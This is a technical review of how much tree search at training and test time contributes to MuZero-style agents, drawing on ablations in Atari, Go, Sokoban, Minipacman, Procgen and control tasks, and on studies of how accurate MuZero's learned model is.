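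Ms. Pacman needed very little search, and agents there learned well with only two simulations per move. This looks inconsistent with the finding of Danihelka and colleagues that MuZero failed to learn Ms. Pacman with four or fewer. The difference probably comes from the policy target. Visit counts are a poor target when there are only a few visits, so for these tests Hamrick and colleagues replaced them with

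$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;P(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\tau}\right),\qquad \tau=0.1$$

where $P$ is the policy prior and $Q$ the average return that the search found for each action, set to zero if it never tried the action.

In the earlier example with two actions, the second action is better but has a prior of 0.3, and the search tries it only once in six simulations. The visit counts are 5 and 1, so a target based on visits gives the second action a probability of only 0.17, lower than its prior. The new formula uses the returns of 0.45 and 0.9 and gives the second action 0.97, so a single visit is enough to correct the policy.

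One simulation earlier, when the search hasn't tried the second action, the same formula gives that action a probability of less than 0.01. An untried action loses nearly all its probability because its return counts as zero. Hamrick and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the target, but they found it worked better than using the value function's estimate for untried actions. They used the same $\tau$ for every task, and suggest that tuning it could help agents with small budgets.

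Later agents that use their simulations more carefully also need fewer of them. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) compared its own search at 8, 16 and 32 simulations with that of an earlier MuZero variant for continuous control, which used 50. Its search did better with 32 simulations than the earlier one did with 50, and going from 8 to 32 improved results on the hard tasks. The number of simulations an agent needs therefore depends on the search method as well as the task.

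### A model that also predicts observations

Many model-based agents, unlike MuZero, learn to predict observations, and search might play a different role in them. Hamrick and colleagues therefore repeated part of their experiment with an added network that reconstructs the observation from each hidden state and a loss term that penalises reconstruction errors. They did this for Learn, Learn+Data and standard MuZero in Minipacman, Sokoban and the three control tasks.

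The final scores hardly changed. Agents started learning earlier in every task except Humanoid, presumably because observations give the network information about the environment even when there is no reward. The largest change was in Acrobot, where the Learn variant obtained some reward after getting none with the original model. Hamrick and colleagues infer that the original model in that variant was so poor that its errors accumulated as the search went deeper.

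Learn's score of −0.1 in Acrobot was therefore due to a poor model as well as the agent's choice of training moves, since a better model partly fixed the failure without changing how the agent chose moves. In a sparse-reward task, an agent that finds no reward has almost nothing to train its model on, and a poor model makes reward harder to find. The check did not include Go or the Atari games, so it leaves open whether predicting observations would change the value of test-time search in Go.

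### Parts of the design in later agents

Later studies have repeated parts of this experiment on other agents. The closest is *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021), which introduced MuZero Unplugged, a version of MuZero that learns entirely from recorded games. Its ablations cover 46 Atari games and include agents that search at test time without having learned from search, one of the combinations that Hamrick and colleagues left out. Every agent learns from the same recordings, so search doesn't affect the training data, and the agents differ only in their policy targets and test-time actions.

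The scores below are medians over the 46 games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the level of the agent that produced the recordings. In both rows, the model learned to predict five steps ahead.

| What the raw policy learned to imitate | Raw policy in evaluation | MCTS in evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded moves | 54.0 | 169.7 |
| Search results | 203.2 | 265.3 |

Using search only in training improves scores more than using it only at test time, which agrees with the results for standard MuZero. The table also shows that the two benefits overlap. Test-time search adds 115.7 points to a policy that only imitates the recordings, but about half as much, 62.1 points, to a policy that has learned from search.

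This is more direct evidence for internalisation than a small drop when search is switched off, because it compares what the same kind of search adds before and after the policy has had a chance to learn from it. The gain shrank even though training on search results also improved the value function, which should have made search at test time more useful. The remaining 62.1 points are substantial. Without test-time search, the agent gets 77% of its full score, compared with the median of 90.3% in the study by Hamrick and colleagues. An agent that learns from recordings cannot try out its own policy and correct its mistakes, which may leave more for search to fix.

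MuZero Unplugged was also tested with one-step lookahead, which uses much less compute than full MCTS and picks the action with the highest predicted value. With networks trained using search, this scored 239.9, closing well over half of the gap between the raw policy and full MCTS. Some of that gain may come from always taking the highest-valued action instead of sampling.

One-step lookahead can also replace tree search in training. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) did this for agents that learn from recorded Atari games and reported scores 43% higher than MuZero Unplugged's. The method took one hour to reach a level that took MuZero Unplugged 17.8 hours on the same hardware. It also added a form of regularisation, so the gains can't be attributed to the shallower search alone, but the result supports the idea that learning a good policy often doesn't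 require looking far ahead.

The evidence on using search to choose training moves is more mixed. *ReZero* (2024), a method for speeding up MuZero-type agents, samples training moves from the raw policy and uses search only to compute targets for stored games. In a comparison with three runs per setting, this didn't significantly reduce performance. But when Hamrick and colleagues stopped using search for training moves, the median fell from 90.3 to 68.5.

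The two results may be compatible. The agents in *ReZero* presumably still search in evaluation, as MuZero normally does, which could make up for a weaker raw policy. They also repeatedly search their stored games with the latest networks. The Learn variant, by contrast, acted on its raw policy in evaluation. Its largest losses were in Acrobot, Go and Ms. Pacman, and the three runs in *ReZero*, which used a different setting, can't rule out a large effect in tasks like those.

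StarCraft II, which hides much of the map from each player and allows a huge number of actions, reverses the usual pattern. *AlphaStar Unplugged* reports that training an agent on search results soon made its policy collapse onto a few actions whose values the network had overestimated. But search at test time helped at every stage of training. It raised an agent trained to imitate human players from 1,425 to 1,578 Elo, which implies winning about 71% of games against the same agent without search.

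The team investigated the collapse by applying search twice. They trained a new policy on the moves that search recommended, then ran search again with the new policy and the old value function. This performed worse than either the new policy alone or the first search. They suspect that search picks unfamiliar actions, for which the value estimates are too high, and that a second round compounds the error. MuZero's policy and search depend on new games to correct the value function as they improve each other, and an agent that learns from recordings gets no new games.

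The StarCraft agent's large gain from test-time search is consistent with the smaller gains elsewhere. Its raw policy, like the one in the first row of the table above, had learned only from human moves, so it had not learned from search results. The study also used only one training run per setting.

*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) separates training from play when comparing search methods. It first compares agents that each train and play with one method, then has all the methods play with the same fixed set of networks. The second comparison isolates the effect of the search method at test time, just as comparing Learn+Data with standard MuZero isolates the effect of searching at all. It also takes much less compute, so it could include chess and a range of search budgets.

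### Leaving out search at test time

Because search adds little in many standard tasks, Hamrick and colleagues suggest that it may be "computationally prudent to avoid using search altogether at test time". In their Atari agents, the encoder has 13 residual blocks and the dynamics function has five. Choosing an action from the raw policy runs the encoder once, while a search with 50 simulations also runs the dynamics function up to 50 times, for a total of up to 263 blocks instead of 13. Blocks differ in how much computation they need, so these counts are only a rough guide to how much work search adds to each move.

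That extra work did not improve the score in Hero, and it raised the score in Ms. Pacman by about 8%. The advice is sensible for those games. It also has some support from research on control. In *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*, Byravan and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to reproduce a planner's behaviour without any loss of performance.

Following the advice would hurt performance substantially in Acrobot and Go, which Hamrick and colleagues name as the only two tasks that benefited strongly from search in evaluation. Sokoban arguably belongs with them. Whether 25 simulations per move are worthwhile there depends on how serious a failure is, and an agent that fails five times as often may be unacceptable even if its average score looks fine. An engineer could not have predicted from the general description of the tasks that Acrobot needs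 test-time search and Humanoid mostly doesn't, but this is easy to check because switching off search requires no new training.

Hamrick and colleagues caution that each agent learned a single task and that most of the environments were deterministic and fully observed. They also take the strength of shallow planning as a sign that popular benchmarks may not require much reasoning. If so, the small benefit of test-time search is partly due to the benchmarks. The agents also had not reached the limit of what MuZero can learn, since their median score of 45,347 in Ms. Pacman is less than a fifth of the 243,401 that Schrittwieser and colleagues reported. The effect of search could grow or shrink with further training.

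All the variants also faced the same kind of task in evaluation as in training, with the same search budget and learned model. A policy that has internalised search has done so for the situations it trained on. Search may help more when the maze is unfamiliar, the search budget is larger, or the model used for search is more accurate than the learned one.

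## Giving a trained MuZero more search, a perfect model or a new maze

The agents in the previous section played with the same search budget, learned model and kind of task as in training. Hamrick and colleagues also changed these conditions after training. They gave trained MuZero agents far more simulations per move, let them search in the real game instead of the learned model, and replaced MCTS with a simpler planner. They also trained a separate set of Minipacman agents on a small number of mazes and tested them on new ones. The researchers expected planning to help in unfamiliar situations as long as the model was good.

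The tests with trained agents cover seven tasks and leave out Go. For the baseline, Hamrick and colleagues re-evaluated ten agents per task, over 50 episodes each in the control tasks and Atari games and 1,000 in Minipacman and Sokoban. A score of 100 is the median result with the usual search budget and the learned model. This baseline differs slightly from the earlier one (558 points instead of 620 in Acrobot, for example).

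### Up to 625 simulations per move

With their usual search budgets, the agents scored 7.4 percentage points higher than they did without search. This agrees with the earlier results, in which switching off search lowered scores by a median of 7.5 points, excluding Go. With 625 simulations per move, at least 12 times the usual number, the agents scored a median of 4.7 points lower than they did with their usual budgets, losing more than half of the gain from search.

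The effect varied by task. The table shows the rank correlation between search budget and score, first for search in the learned model and then for search in the simulator, which is the subject of the next test.

| Task | Budget in training | Correlation, learned model | Correlation, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 50 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Sokoban | 25 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Humanoid | 50 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
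| Cheetah | 50 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Hero | 50 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Ms. Pacman | 50 | −0.23 | 0.97 |
| Minipacman | 10 | −0.39 | 0.46 |

With the learned model, more search reliably changes performance only in Acrobot, Sokoban and Minipacman. Performance improves in Acrobot and Sokoban, though Hamrick and colleagues describe the improvement as slight. Sokoban had little room for improvement, since the agents already solved 96% of the puzzles. In Minipacman, performance gets worse. The Minipacman agents trained with only 10 simulations per move, so 625 is more than 60 times the number used in training, compared with 25 times in Sokoban and 12.5 times in Acrobot. The ghosts' random moves, which MuZero's model can't represent, may also hurt performance more in a larger tree.

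Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the overall decline may come from model errors accumulating in deeper searches. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* later found that extra simulations helped in 9×9 Go and in Gomoku, a game of getting five stones in a row. The decline in its Ms. Pacman agent's performance came with thousands of simulations, more than 50 times the 18 used in training. Hamrick and colleagues may have seen no reliable change in that game because they stopped at 12.5 times the number used in training.

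Hamrick and colleagues speculate that if extra simulations help so little, the computation may be better used to train the agent further on experience it has already collected, as MuZero Reanalyze does. They did not test this.

### Searching in the real game

To find out how much the learned model's errors lowered performance, Hamrick and colleagues let the same agents search in the simulator. The simulator returns the true next state and reward for every action the search tries, while the policy prior and value estimates still come from the trained networks.

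Every task except Hero now showed a positive correlation between budget and score, but with 25, 125 or 625 simulations the agents scored a median of only about 2 points above the baseline. With the learned model, they had scored 4.7 points below the baseline at 625 simulations, so model errors lowered the score by roughly 7 points at that budget. The errors lowered it much less at the budgets the agents trained with.

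This test bears on the two explanations that Schrittwieser and colleagues gave for the small benefit of search in Atari. Replacing the learned model with the real game removed model errors but barely raised scores in most of these tasks, so those errors can't be the main reason that search adds so little. The raw policy may already have learned most of what search can find. The value function may also be too unreliable to guide a better search, because using the real game doesn't correct the value estimates at the leaves. In Sokoban, the agent already solves 96% of puzzles, so even perfect play could add only about 4 percentage points.

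In Ms. Pacman, by contrast, the agent's score more than doubled from a baseline of about 45,000 when it searched with 625 simulations in the simulator. In the earlier experiment, the agent had scored about 92% of its full score without any search. On these numbers, search could add more than 100 points on the normalised scale, but search with the learned model adds fewer than 10. We would expect this if errors in the learned model were preventing search from helping much more.

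But the simulator also tracks how long the ghosts will stay edible before they become dangerous again. The agent can't work this out because it receives only the last four frames and has no other memory. A search in the simulator can therefore follow a chase to its end and show whether Ms. Pacman catches the ghost or dies. A learned model could not do this reliably without that information, however well it was trained.

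Hamrick and colleagues warn that the gain may overestimate what a realistic model could achieve, because the simulator gives the search access to a timer that the agent can't observe. We can't tell from the score how much of the gain comes from accurate predictions and how much from the hidden timer. Separating the two would require a simulator that hides the timer from the search, or an agent that can observe it.

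### Breadth-first search and the value function

Hamrick and colleagues next replaced MCTS with their version of breadth-first search, which ignores the policy prior and plays the action with the highest value. Scores collapsed with any amount of this search, in both the learned model and the simulator. The simulator gives exact next states and rewards, so the value function is the only learned component that affects the decision there.

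In Sokoban, the agent has five actions, so a breadth-first search with five simulations tries each action once, and the agent plays the one with the highest estimated value. This agent did much worse than one that used the raw policy without looking ahead. Breadth-first search also backs up the maximum value instead of the average, but that can't explain the failure, because with only one estimate per action, the maximum and the average are the same.

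The cause is the value function's training data, which comes from the agent's own games. A trained agent rarely takes actions to which its policy assigns low probability, so the data includes few of the states they lead to, and value estimates for those states can be far off.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the best of the five actions leads to a state worth 0.9 and the other four lead to states worth 0.7. The raw policy gives the best action a probability of 0.96 and each of the others 0.01. The value function is accurate for the best action's state, which is familiar, but its estimates for the other four have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each of those estimates has a 16% chance of exceeding 0.9, and the chance that at least one does is 50%. Breadth-first search would therefore choose a wrong action half the time, and few of its attempts at a Sokoban puzzle would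 succeed. An agent that samples from the raw policy would choose a wrong action 4% of the time. Although the errors are as often too low as too high, the search favors overestimates because it picks the action with the highest estimate.

MCTS would do well with the same value function because the prior limits which actions it tries. In the simplified selection formula used for the two-action example, an untried action with a prior of 0.01 scores $0.0125\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ simulations, while the best action always scores at least 0.9. The search would not try any of the other four actions until it had run more than 5,000 simulations, so with an ordinary budget it would never use the bad estimates.

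Hamrick and colleagues expect the same problem in any planner that relies on the value function without the prior in a task with sparse rewards. A short search in such a task usually finds no reward, so the planner ranks actions by the value estimates alone.

Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, found the same failure in Rainbow agents, which are model-free and learn to estimate the return of each action in Atari games. They added an exhaustive search to trained agents and ran it in an exact Atari emulator. In many cases the search lowered the score, sometimes to the level of random play. The drop was particularly severe when the search looked only one step ahead.

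Their example from Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball from falling, shows how this happens. The ball is dropping and the agent should move left, and its own estimates rank that action highest. After one step of search, however, the state reached by moving left has the lowest value, so the search picks right. The low value is correct, because the agent is about to lose. The other states look better only because the agent has hardly ever seen them, and its estimates for them tend towards the higher values of ordinary play. One-step search agreed with the agent's own choice in only 18% of states in Breakout and 2% in Frostbite.

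Hallak and colleagues then corrected for the effect. For a search of depth $d$, they subtract

$$\gamma^d\,(B_e - B_o)$$

from the value of every action except the one the original agent prefers. $B_o$ is the amount by which random errors inflate the highest leaf value below the preferred action, and $B_e$ is the same quantity for the other actions. They estimate how noisy the values are from the agent's own prediction errors. In the Sokoban example, $B_o$ is zero and $B_e$ is about 0.21, and subtracting 0.21 from the four unfamiliar actions reduces the chance of a wrong choice from 50% to about 8% if we ignore the discount.

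With this correction, the Rainbow agents' scores rose as the search went deeper, and in several games they more than doubled. As in the Ms. Pacman test, the emulator contains hidden state, so a realistic model might achieve less. But the losses and the gains came with the same emulator and the same networks, so the difference was due to how the search handled unreliable values.

A one-step search without a prior can still work. In the MuZero Unplugged experiments, choosing the action with the highest value after one step clearly improved on the raw policy. One possible reason is that the value function was trained on another agent's recordings, which may contain a wider range of actions than a trained policy would take. How accurately a value function rates unlikely actions would then depend on its training data.

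*What model does MuZero learn?* found that the prior also protects MuZero from errors in its learned model, by steering the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. Overestimated values are a problem in control tasks too. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adding search to one agent increased overestimation and lowered performance.

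### Minipacman agents in new mazes

In the tests so far, the agents played tasks they had been trained on, so search may have had little to add. Hamrick and colleagues therefore trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones, with search budgets of up to 3,125 simulations.

One test used new mazes from the same generator as the training mazes. The generator carves corridors in a grid of 15 by 19 squares and removes some of the remaining walls at random, and the game starts with two ghosts on average. The other test used the standard Minipacman maze, which has a hand-designed layout similar to Ms. Pacman's and always starts with one ghost. The results were similar in both tests.

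With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations. Beyond that, scores fell sharply, which Hamrick and colleagues attribute to model errors that compound over longer imagined trajectories. The correlation between search budget and score was −0.54 on both the generated mazes and the standard maze. With the simulator, it was 0.25 on the generated mazes and 0.33 on the standard maze. The agents trained on the fewest mazes gained the most from searching with the simulator, so search with an accurate model can make up for some missing experience.

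More search can't make up for much of what an agent misses by not training on the type of maze used in the test. Even with a perfect simulator, scores levelled off far below those of agents that had trained directly on that type. The number of training mazes explained about three times as much of the variation in scores as the search budget did.

The size of the search tree helps to explain the plateau. Minipacman has five actions, so searching every sequence of three moves takes 155 simulations, and every sequence of five takes 3,905. Even the largest budget is too small to cover every five-move sequence, and clearing the maze takes many more moves than that. Within those few moves, the simulator can reveal a wall or a nearby ghost that the policy has misjudged. To look further ahead, the search has to rely on the policy prior to choose which moves to explore and on the value function to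 judge what happens afterwards. Both were trained on only a few mazes and may be wrong in this one.

At 3,125 simulations, scores fell even in the simulator, so model errors can't be responsible. Hamrick and colleagues attribute the drop to the same problem that made breadth-first search fail. With five actions and $c = 1.25$, the prior's weight $\lambda_N$ falls from 0.26 at 10 simulations to 0.02 at 3,125. The search therefore spends more time on unlikely actions, where the value function is least reliable, and is more likely to choose an action whose value it overestimates. The decline is milder than with breadth-first search because the prior still has some influence.

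Minipacman's random ghosts make it a hard test for the learned model, and it was the only task in which larger search budgets reliably lowered agents' scores in familiar mazes. A learned model might support more search in unfamiliar levels of a more predictable game. The simulator results don't depend on the quality of the learned model, so they are better evidence that the policy and value function also limit what search can do.

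Hamrick and colleagues conclude from this that search won't work well in a new situation if the policy and value function don't work there, and that if they do work, it is unclear why the agent needs a model. The argument applies to planners that, like MuZero's, stop after some number of moves and use a learned estimate for the rest. It also allows for intermediate cases, such as the agents trained on few mazes, whose networks were poor but good enough for an accurate search to improve on them.

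### New levels in Procgen

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested MuZero on a much wider range of unfamiliar levels using Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games that generate new levels automatically. Each agent trained on 500 levels of a game and then played levels it had never seen. Each game's scores are scaled from 0, the lowest possible, to 1, the highest.

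| Agent | Steps the model learns to predict | Search in training and play | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | no | 0.36 |
| Q-learning with a model | 5 | no | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 5 | yes | 0.50 |

Anand and colleagues attribute part of MuZero's success on new levels to planning, but their study does not isolate test-time search. MuZero differs from the second agent in its training objective and in how it chooses moves, both during training and on the new levels. They use "planning" for some combination of these differences, and conclude that the best results come from using the model for "action selection and/or policy optimization". The 0.05 difference between the second agent and MuZero could come entirely from better training. To isolate test-time search, they would have had to retest the trained MuZero agents on the new levels with search switched off.

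The other 0.09 of the difference between Q-learning and MuZero comes from learning a five-step model without searching in it. Predicting several steps ahead presumably forces the network to represent the game better.

The number of training levels mattered far more than any of this. MuZero scored 0.07 on new levels after training on 10 levels, 0.29 after 100, 0.50 after 500 and 0.68 after training on an unlimited number, while its score on the training levels stayed close to 0.72. The results for 10 and 100 levels come from single runs, but the differences are large. All these agents searched with 50 simulations per move during evaluation, so test-time search can't have made up for much of the shortage of training levels. This matches the Minipacman results for search in the learned model.

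Search may even have hurt MuZero in some games. In Fruitbot, MuZero scored 0.31 on new levels, compared with 0.72 for the Q-learning agent that had a model but didn't search. In Chaser, the scores were 0.24 and 0.68. Anand and colleagues blame poor models, whose errors compound during planning. When they added a training objective that improved the model's predictions of its own future states, MuZero's score in Chaser rose to 0.89. But searching with a poor model also produces poor targets for training the policy, so we can't tell from these scores whether any harm came from search during training or during play.

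## What MuZero's learned model can support

Hamrick and colleagues let trained agents search in the real game to measure how many points the agents lost to the model's errors. They couldn't tell from the scores where in the search those errors arise or how MuZero handles them. Two later studies tested the model itself. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2024), Jinke He, Thomas Moerland and Frans Oliehoek compared the rewards the model predicts with the rewards the environment gives. In *Interpreting the Learned Model in MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues turned the model's hidden states back into pictures of the game and tracked their accuracy over long sequences of moves. They expanded the paper in 2025 as *Demystifying MuZero Planning*.

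### Value equivalence

A model can be good enough for planning without matching the world in every respect. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise using the Bellman update, which computes the value of a state from the next reward and the value of the states that may follow. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the update is

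$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\right]$$

where $r$ gives the environment's rewards and $p$ its transition probabilities. A model has its own versions of $r$ and $p$, which produce an update $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v$. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if the two updates agree for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$.

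A value-equivalent model of a video game can leave out scenery that never affects the score, which saves memory and computation. Grimm counts MuZero among the methods that rely on value equivalence. MuZero's hidden states don't have to reproduce the screen.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) extends the definition from one update to infinitely many. The model must then give the true value function of every policy in $\Pi$. A simplified version of MuZero's training loss is an upper bound on the model's error under this definition, so reducing the loss should bring the model closer to value equivalence.

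How useful a value-equivalent model is for planning depends heavily on the choice of $\Pi$. In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it and earns 1 point for every step the pole stays up. Suppose a model predicts a reward of 1 after every action. With a discount factor of 0.997, it always predicts a return of 9.87 over the next ten steps. This is correct for every policy that keeps the pole up, so the model is value equivalent for all of those policies over ten steps. But it is useless for choosing an action, because it predicts the same return for pushes that drop the pole.

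A model guarantees optimal planning only if it is value equivalent for all deterministic policies, including terrible ones. MuZero trains its model only on actions that its agents have played, so its training does not ensure this.

### Predictions for unfamiliar policies

He and colleagues therefore expected the model to be less accurate for policies that differed more from the ones that had collected its training data. They trained 30 agents in Cart Pole, 30 in a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, where the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it, and 10 in Breakout. All three environments are deterministic and fully observed, so random events like the ghosts' moves in Minipacman can't explain the model's errors.

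For a sequence of $h$ actions from a real state, they compared the received rewards $u$ with the model's predicted rewards $r$:

$$\left|\sum_{k=1}^{h}\gamma^{k-1}\left(u_{t+k}-r^k\right)\right|$$

To test a policy, they averaged the difference over the action sequences the policy would produce. This measure excludes the value network, so it isolates the model's own predictions.

For the policy that collected the data, errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily with the horizon $h$. The longest horizon was the number of steps the model was trained to predict, 10 in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. So MuZero's model isn't fully value equivalent even for its own agent's policy.

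He et al. then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. Cart Pole has two available actions and the others have four, so there were 256 sequences in each environment. In all three environments and at every stage of training tested, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to play. This trend seemed to strengthen with training, possibly because the policy became more deterministic.

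No sensible player would choose most of those 256 sequences, so a planner may not need accurate predictions for them. A more relevant test is whether the model can recognise a better policy than the current one. He and colleagues used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage of training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on the better policies that the agent learned later. This pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn noticeably different rewards. With a 50-step horizon, errors were much larger in all three environments and the mismatch between models and policies was clearer.

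A search in the model can't find a much better policy if the model gives that policy the wrong value. Training can still make progress in small steps, because each slightly better policy produces new games, and the model is then trained on the situations that policy leads to. At test time the model is no longer trained, so it can't learn from any new behavior found by the search.

### Search with and without MuZero's prior

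The agents in this study played substantially better with search than with their raw policies throughout training, and the gain was larger than Hamrick and colleagues found in most of their tasks. Some of this gain may come from how actions were sampled. In Cart Pole, the search policy's temperature ended at 0.25, which would reduce a 10% chance of playing the worse of two actions to less than 0.02%. He and colleagues sampled the raw policy without this sharpening. In Breakout, the temperature stayed at 1, so sharpening can't explain the gain there.

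Even a real gain from search may not come from the model, because the value network also rates the leaves. To remove the value network's contribution, He et al. estimated each leaf's value with a random rollout, which plays random actions in the model and adds up the predicted rewards. They limited planning to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout.

They ran this search in both the learned model and the true one, using MuZero's own policy prior and a uniform prior in each. The uniform prior gives every action the same probability, which lets the search explore freely. The table compares the results for the learned model with those for the raw policy and the true model.

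| Environment | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, MuZero's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some extent after some training, but far below the true model | Beats the raw policy with enough simulations, but far below the true model |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Beats the raw policy with enough simulations, but far below the true model |
| Breakout | Fails completely | Improves with more simulations, but never beats the raw policy |

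He et al. attribute the failures to the model's errors on unfamiliar actions. Under the selection formula, a uniform prior quickly leads the search to such actions. In the earlier Sokoban example, a strong prior kept the search on the best action for more than 5,000 simulations. If all five actions had a prior of 0.2 and the first simulation went to the best action, the search would try another after only 15 simulations. The same happens at every level of the tree, so most simulated games soon contain actions that the agent would hardly ever play. If the model overestimates the rewards from some of those actions, the search keeps returning to them.

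The length of the simulated games probably matters too. The limit on simulated steps is 1.6 times the number the model learned to predict in Cart Pole (where the limit is 16), 6.4 times in Breakout and 12.8 times in Lunar Lander. Free search had some success only in Cart Pole, where the model has to extrapolate least and there are only two actions.

With the true model, the gap between the two priors shrank quickly as the number of simulations grew, as it should if the prior only saves time. With the learned model, the gap didn't shrink quickly, and outside Breakout it was also consistently larger. This suggests that the prior also keeps the search away from the model's worst errors. To check this, He and colleagues compared the learned model's errors on the sequences that each search simulated in Cart Pole. Errors were smaller with MuZero's prior, and the visit counts also stayed closer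 to that prior. *Exploring Learned Abstract Models For Efficient Planning and Learning* (He, 2025) concludes that the prior both makes the search more efficient and compensates for flaws in the model.

The direct check used agents after only 2,000 of 100,000 training steps, in the simplest of the three environments. The networks were also tiny (in Cart Pole, the hidden state has eight numbers and the layers have 16 units), so a larger model might generalise better to actions the agent seldom plays.

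Breakout is also a less clear case than the other two. The full agents gained from search there, but the gain disappeared when random rollouts replaced the value network. The paddle has to meet the ball, so a rollout that moves it at random poorly estimates how a competent player would do from the same position. The gain may therefore have disappeared as much because of the random rollouts as because of flaws in the model. The result does suggest that search needs the value network to improve play in Breakout.

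Jinke He and colleagues speculate that MuZero owes its success less to planning than to better internal representations, which it acquires by learning to predict several steps ahead. This idea fits the Procgen results of Anand and colleagues, in which learning a five-step model raised scores on new levels even when the agent did not search with it.

### How errors grow with depth

Guei and colleagues asked instead why MuZero plays so well if its model is inaccurate. They trained one agent for each of five games (9×9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong) and added a decoder, a network that reconstructs the board or screen from a hidden state. In the Atari games, they also trained the dynamics function to predict hidden states that match the ones the encoder computes from the real screen.

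These additions seem to have had little effect on how well the agents played. With the decoder, the Go agent's rating was 89 Elo higher, and the Breakout agent's average score was 359 instead of 383. Across different weights for the added training terms, the Go agent's rating ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend, so an 89-point difference means little. Hamrick and colleagues also found a small effect when they tested a similar addition.

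Guei and colleagues took recorded games, fed the moves through the dynamics function and decoded the resulting states. In Go and Gomoku, the stones stayed clear for a few steps but were blurred by step 20. The Atari reconstructions were worse, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, the ball was missing even before the model predicted any steps, so the encoder had not stored it in a form the decoder could recover.

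When MuZero's model was unrolled from the first move of a game to the last, the decoded positions in the board games still followed the real game. In the Atari games, they did so only when the model was restarted from a real observation five steps earlier, which is as far as it had been unrolled in training.

In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, the errors levelled off after about 100 steps. The average error was generally larger over 500 games from the beginning of training, whose positions the trained agent rarely meets, than over 500 games from the end. This agrees with what He and colleagues found for unlikely actions.

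MuZero's value estimates can be accurate even when the boards decoded from its hidden states are blurry. In one Gomoku search that ran past the end of the game, White got five in a row after Black had already won. The decoded boards for such impossible positions were blurry, but the model still gave Black a value of about 0.99. Across 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end and then deteriorated. Those hidden states still encoded the result of the game, although they no longer represented a possible board. Value equivalence allows this kind of inaccuracy.

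### Averaging over the tree

MCTS ranks actions by averages of many estimates, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. To see how much this helps, Guei and colleagues averaged the model's value predictions over $N$ consecutive steps of a game and compared the result with the average value the network gave when it observed the real positions. They used $N = 1$, 15 and 30, which in the board games are the average tree depths with 1, 400 and more than 10,000 simulations.

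In Gomoku, the mean squared error of single predictions levelled off at about 0.2. That is a typical error of 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1, large enough to make an even position look clearly won. Averaging over 15 or 30 steps reduced the error substantially, and it did so in Go as well. In Pong it made no difference. A simple formula accounts for both results. If each prediction has a constant bias $b$ and an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared error of the average is

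$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

If all of Gomoku's error were random, averaging 15 predictions would reduce it from 0.2 to 0.013. If half came from a constant bias, the error would fall only to 0.107. Successive predictions come from the same unrolled sequence, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, and the real reduction will be smaller than this calculation gives. Averaging would not remove the bias in Pong, where the predictions were consistently too high or too low.

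*Demystifying MuZero Planning* adds a theoretical argument based on UCT, an older form of MCTS that converges on the best action as the number of simulations grows. If every estimate for action $a$ is its true value $\mu_a$ plus an error, the search ranks actions by $\mu_a+\Delta_a$, where $\Delta_a$ is the action's average error. The search still converges on the best action if $\Delta_a$ shrinks to zero for every action.

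The argument is sound, but its condition is hard to meet. Suppose the better of two actions has a true value of 0.6 and is overestimated by 0.05 on average, while the worse one has a true value of 0.5 and is overestimated by 0.2. The search then compares 0.65 with 0.70 and prefers the worse action however long it runs. If both were overestimated by 0.2, the ranking would be correct, which may be why a steady bias does no harm in Pong. Guei and colleagues measured average errors only along moves that the agents had played. A search has to compare those moves with the alternatives, for which the experiments by He and colleagues give reason to expect larger errors.

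The reference values also came from MuZero's own network. If the network misjudges a real position and the unrolled state in the same way, the comparison shows no error.

### More simulations in five games

Guei and colleagues then varied the search budget up to about 10,000 simulations per move and expressed each agent's strength relative to its strength with 400 simulations, which they set at 100%. Their plot runs from 60% to 140%. The agents had trained with 16 simulations per move in the board games and 18 in Atari, so even 400 is more than 20 times their training budget.

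| Game | Effect of averaging on value errors | Strength with more than 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | Much smaller errors | Keeps rising above 100% |
| Gomoku | Much smaller errors | Keeps rising above 100% |
| Pong | No change | Stays at 100% |
| Breakout | Not measured | Falls once the budget reaches thousands |
| Ms. Pacman | Not measured | Falls once the budget reaches thousands |

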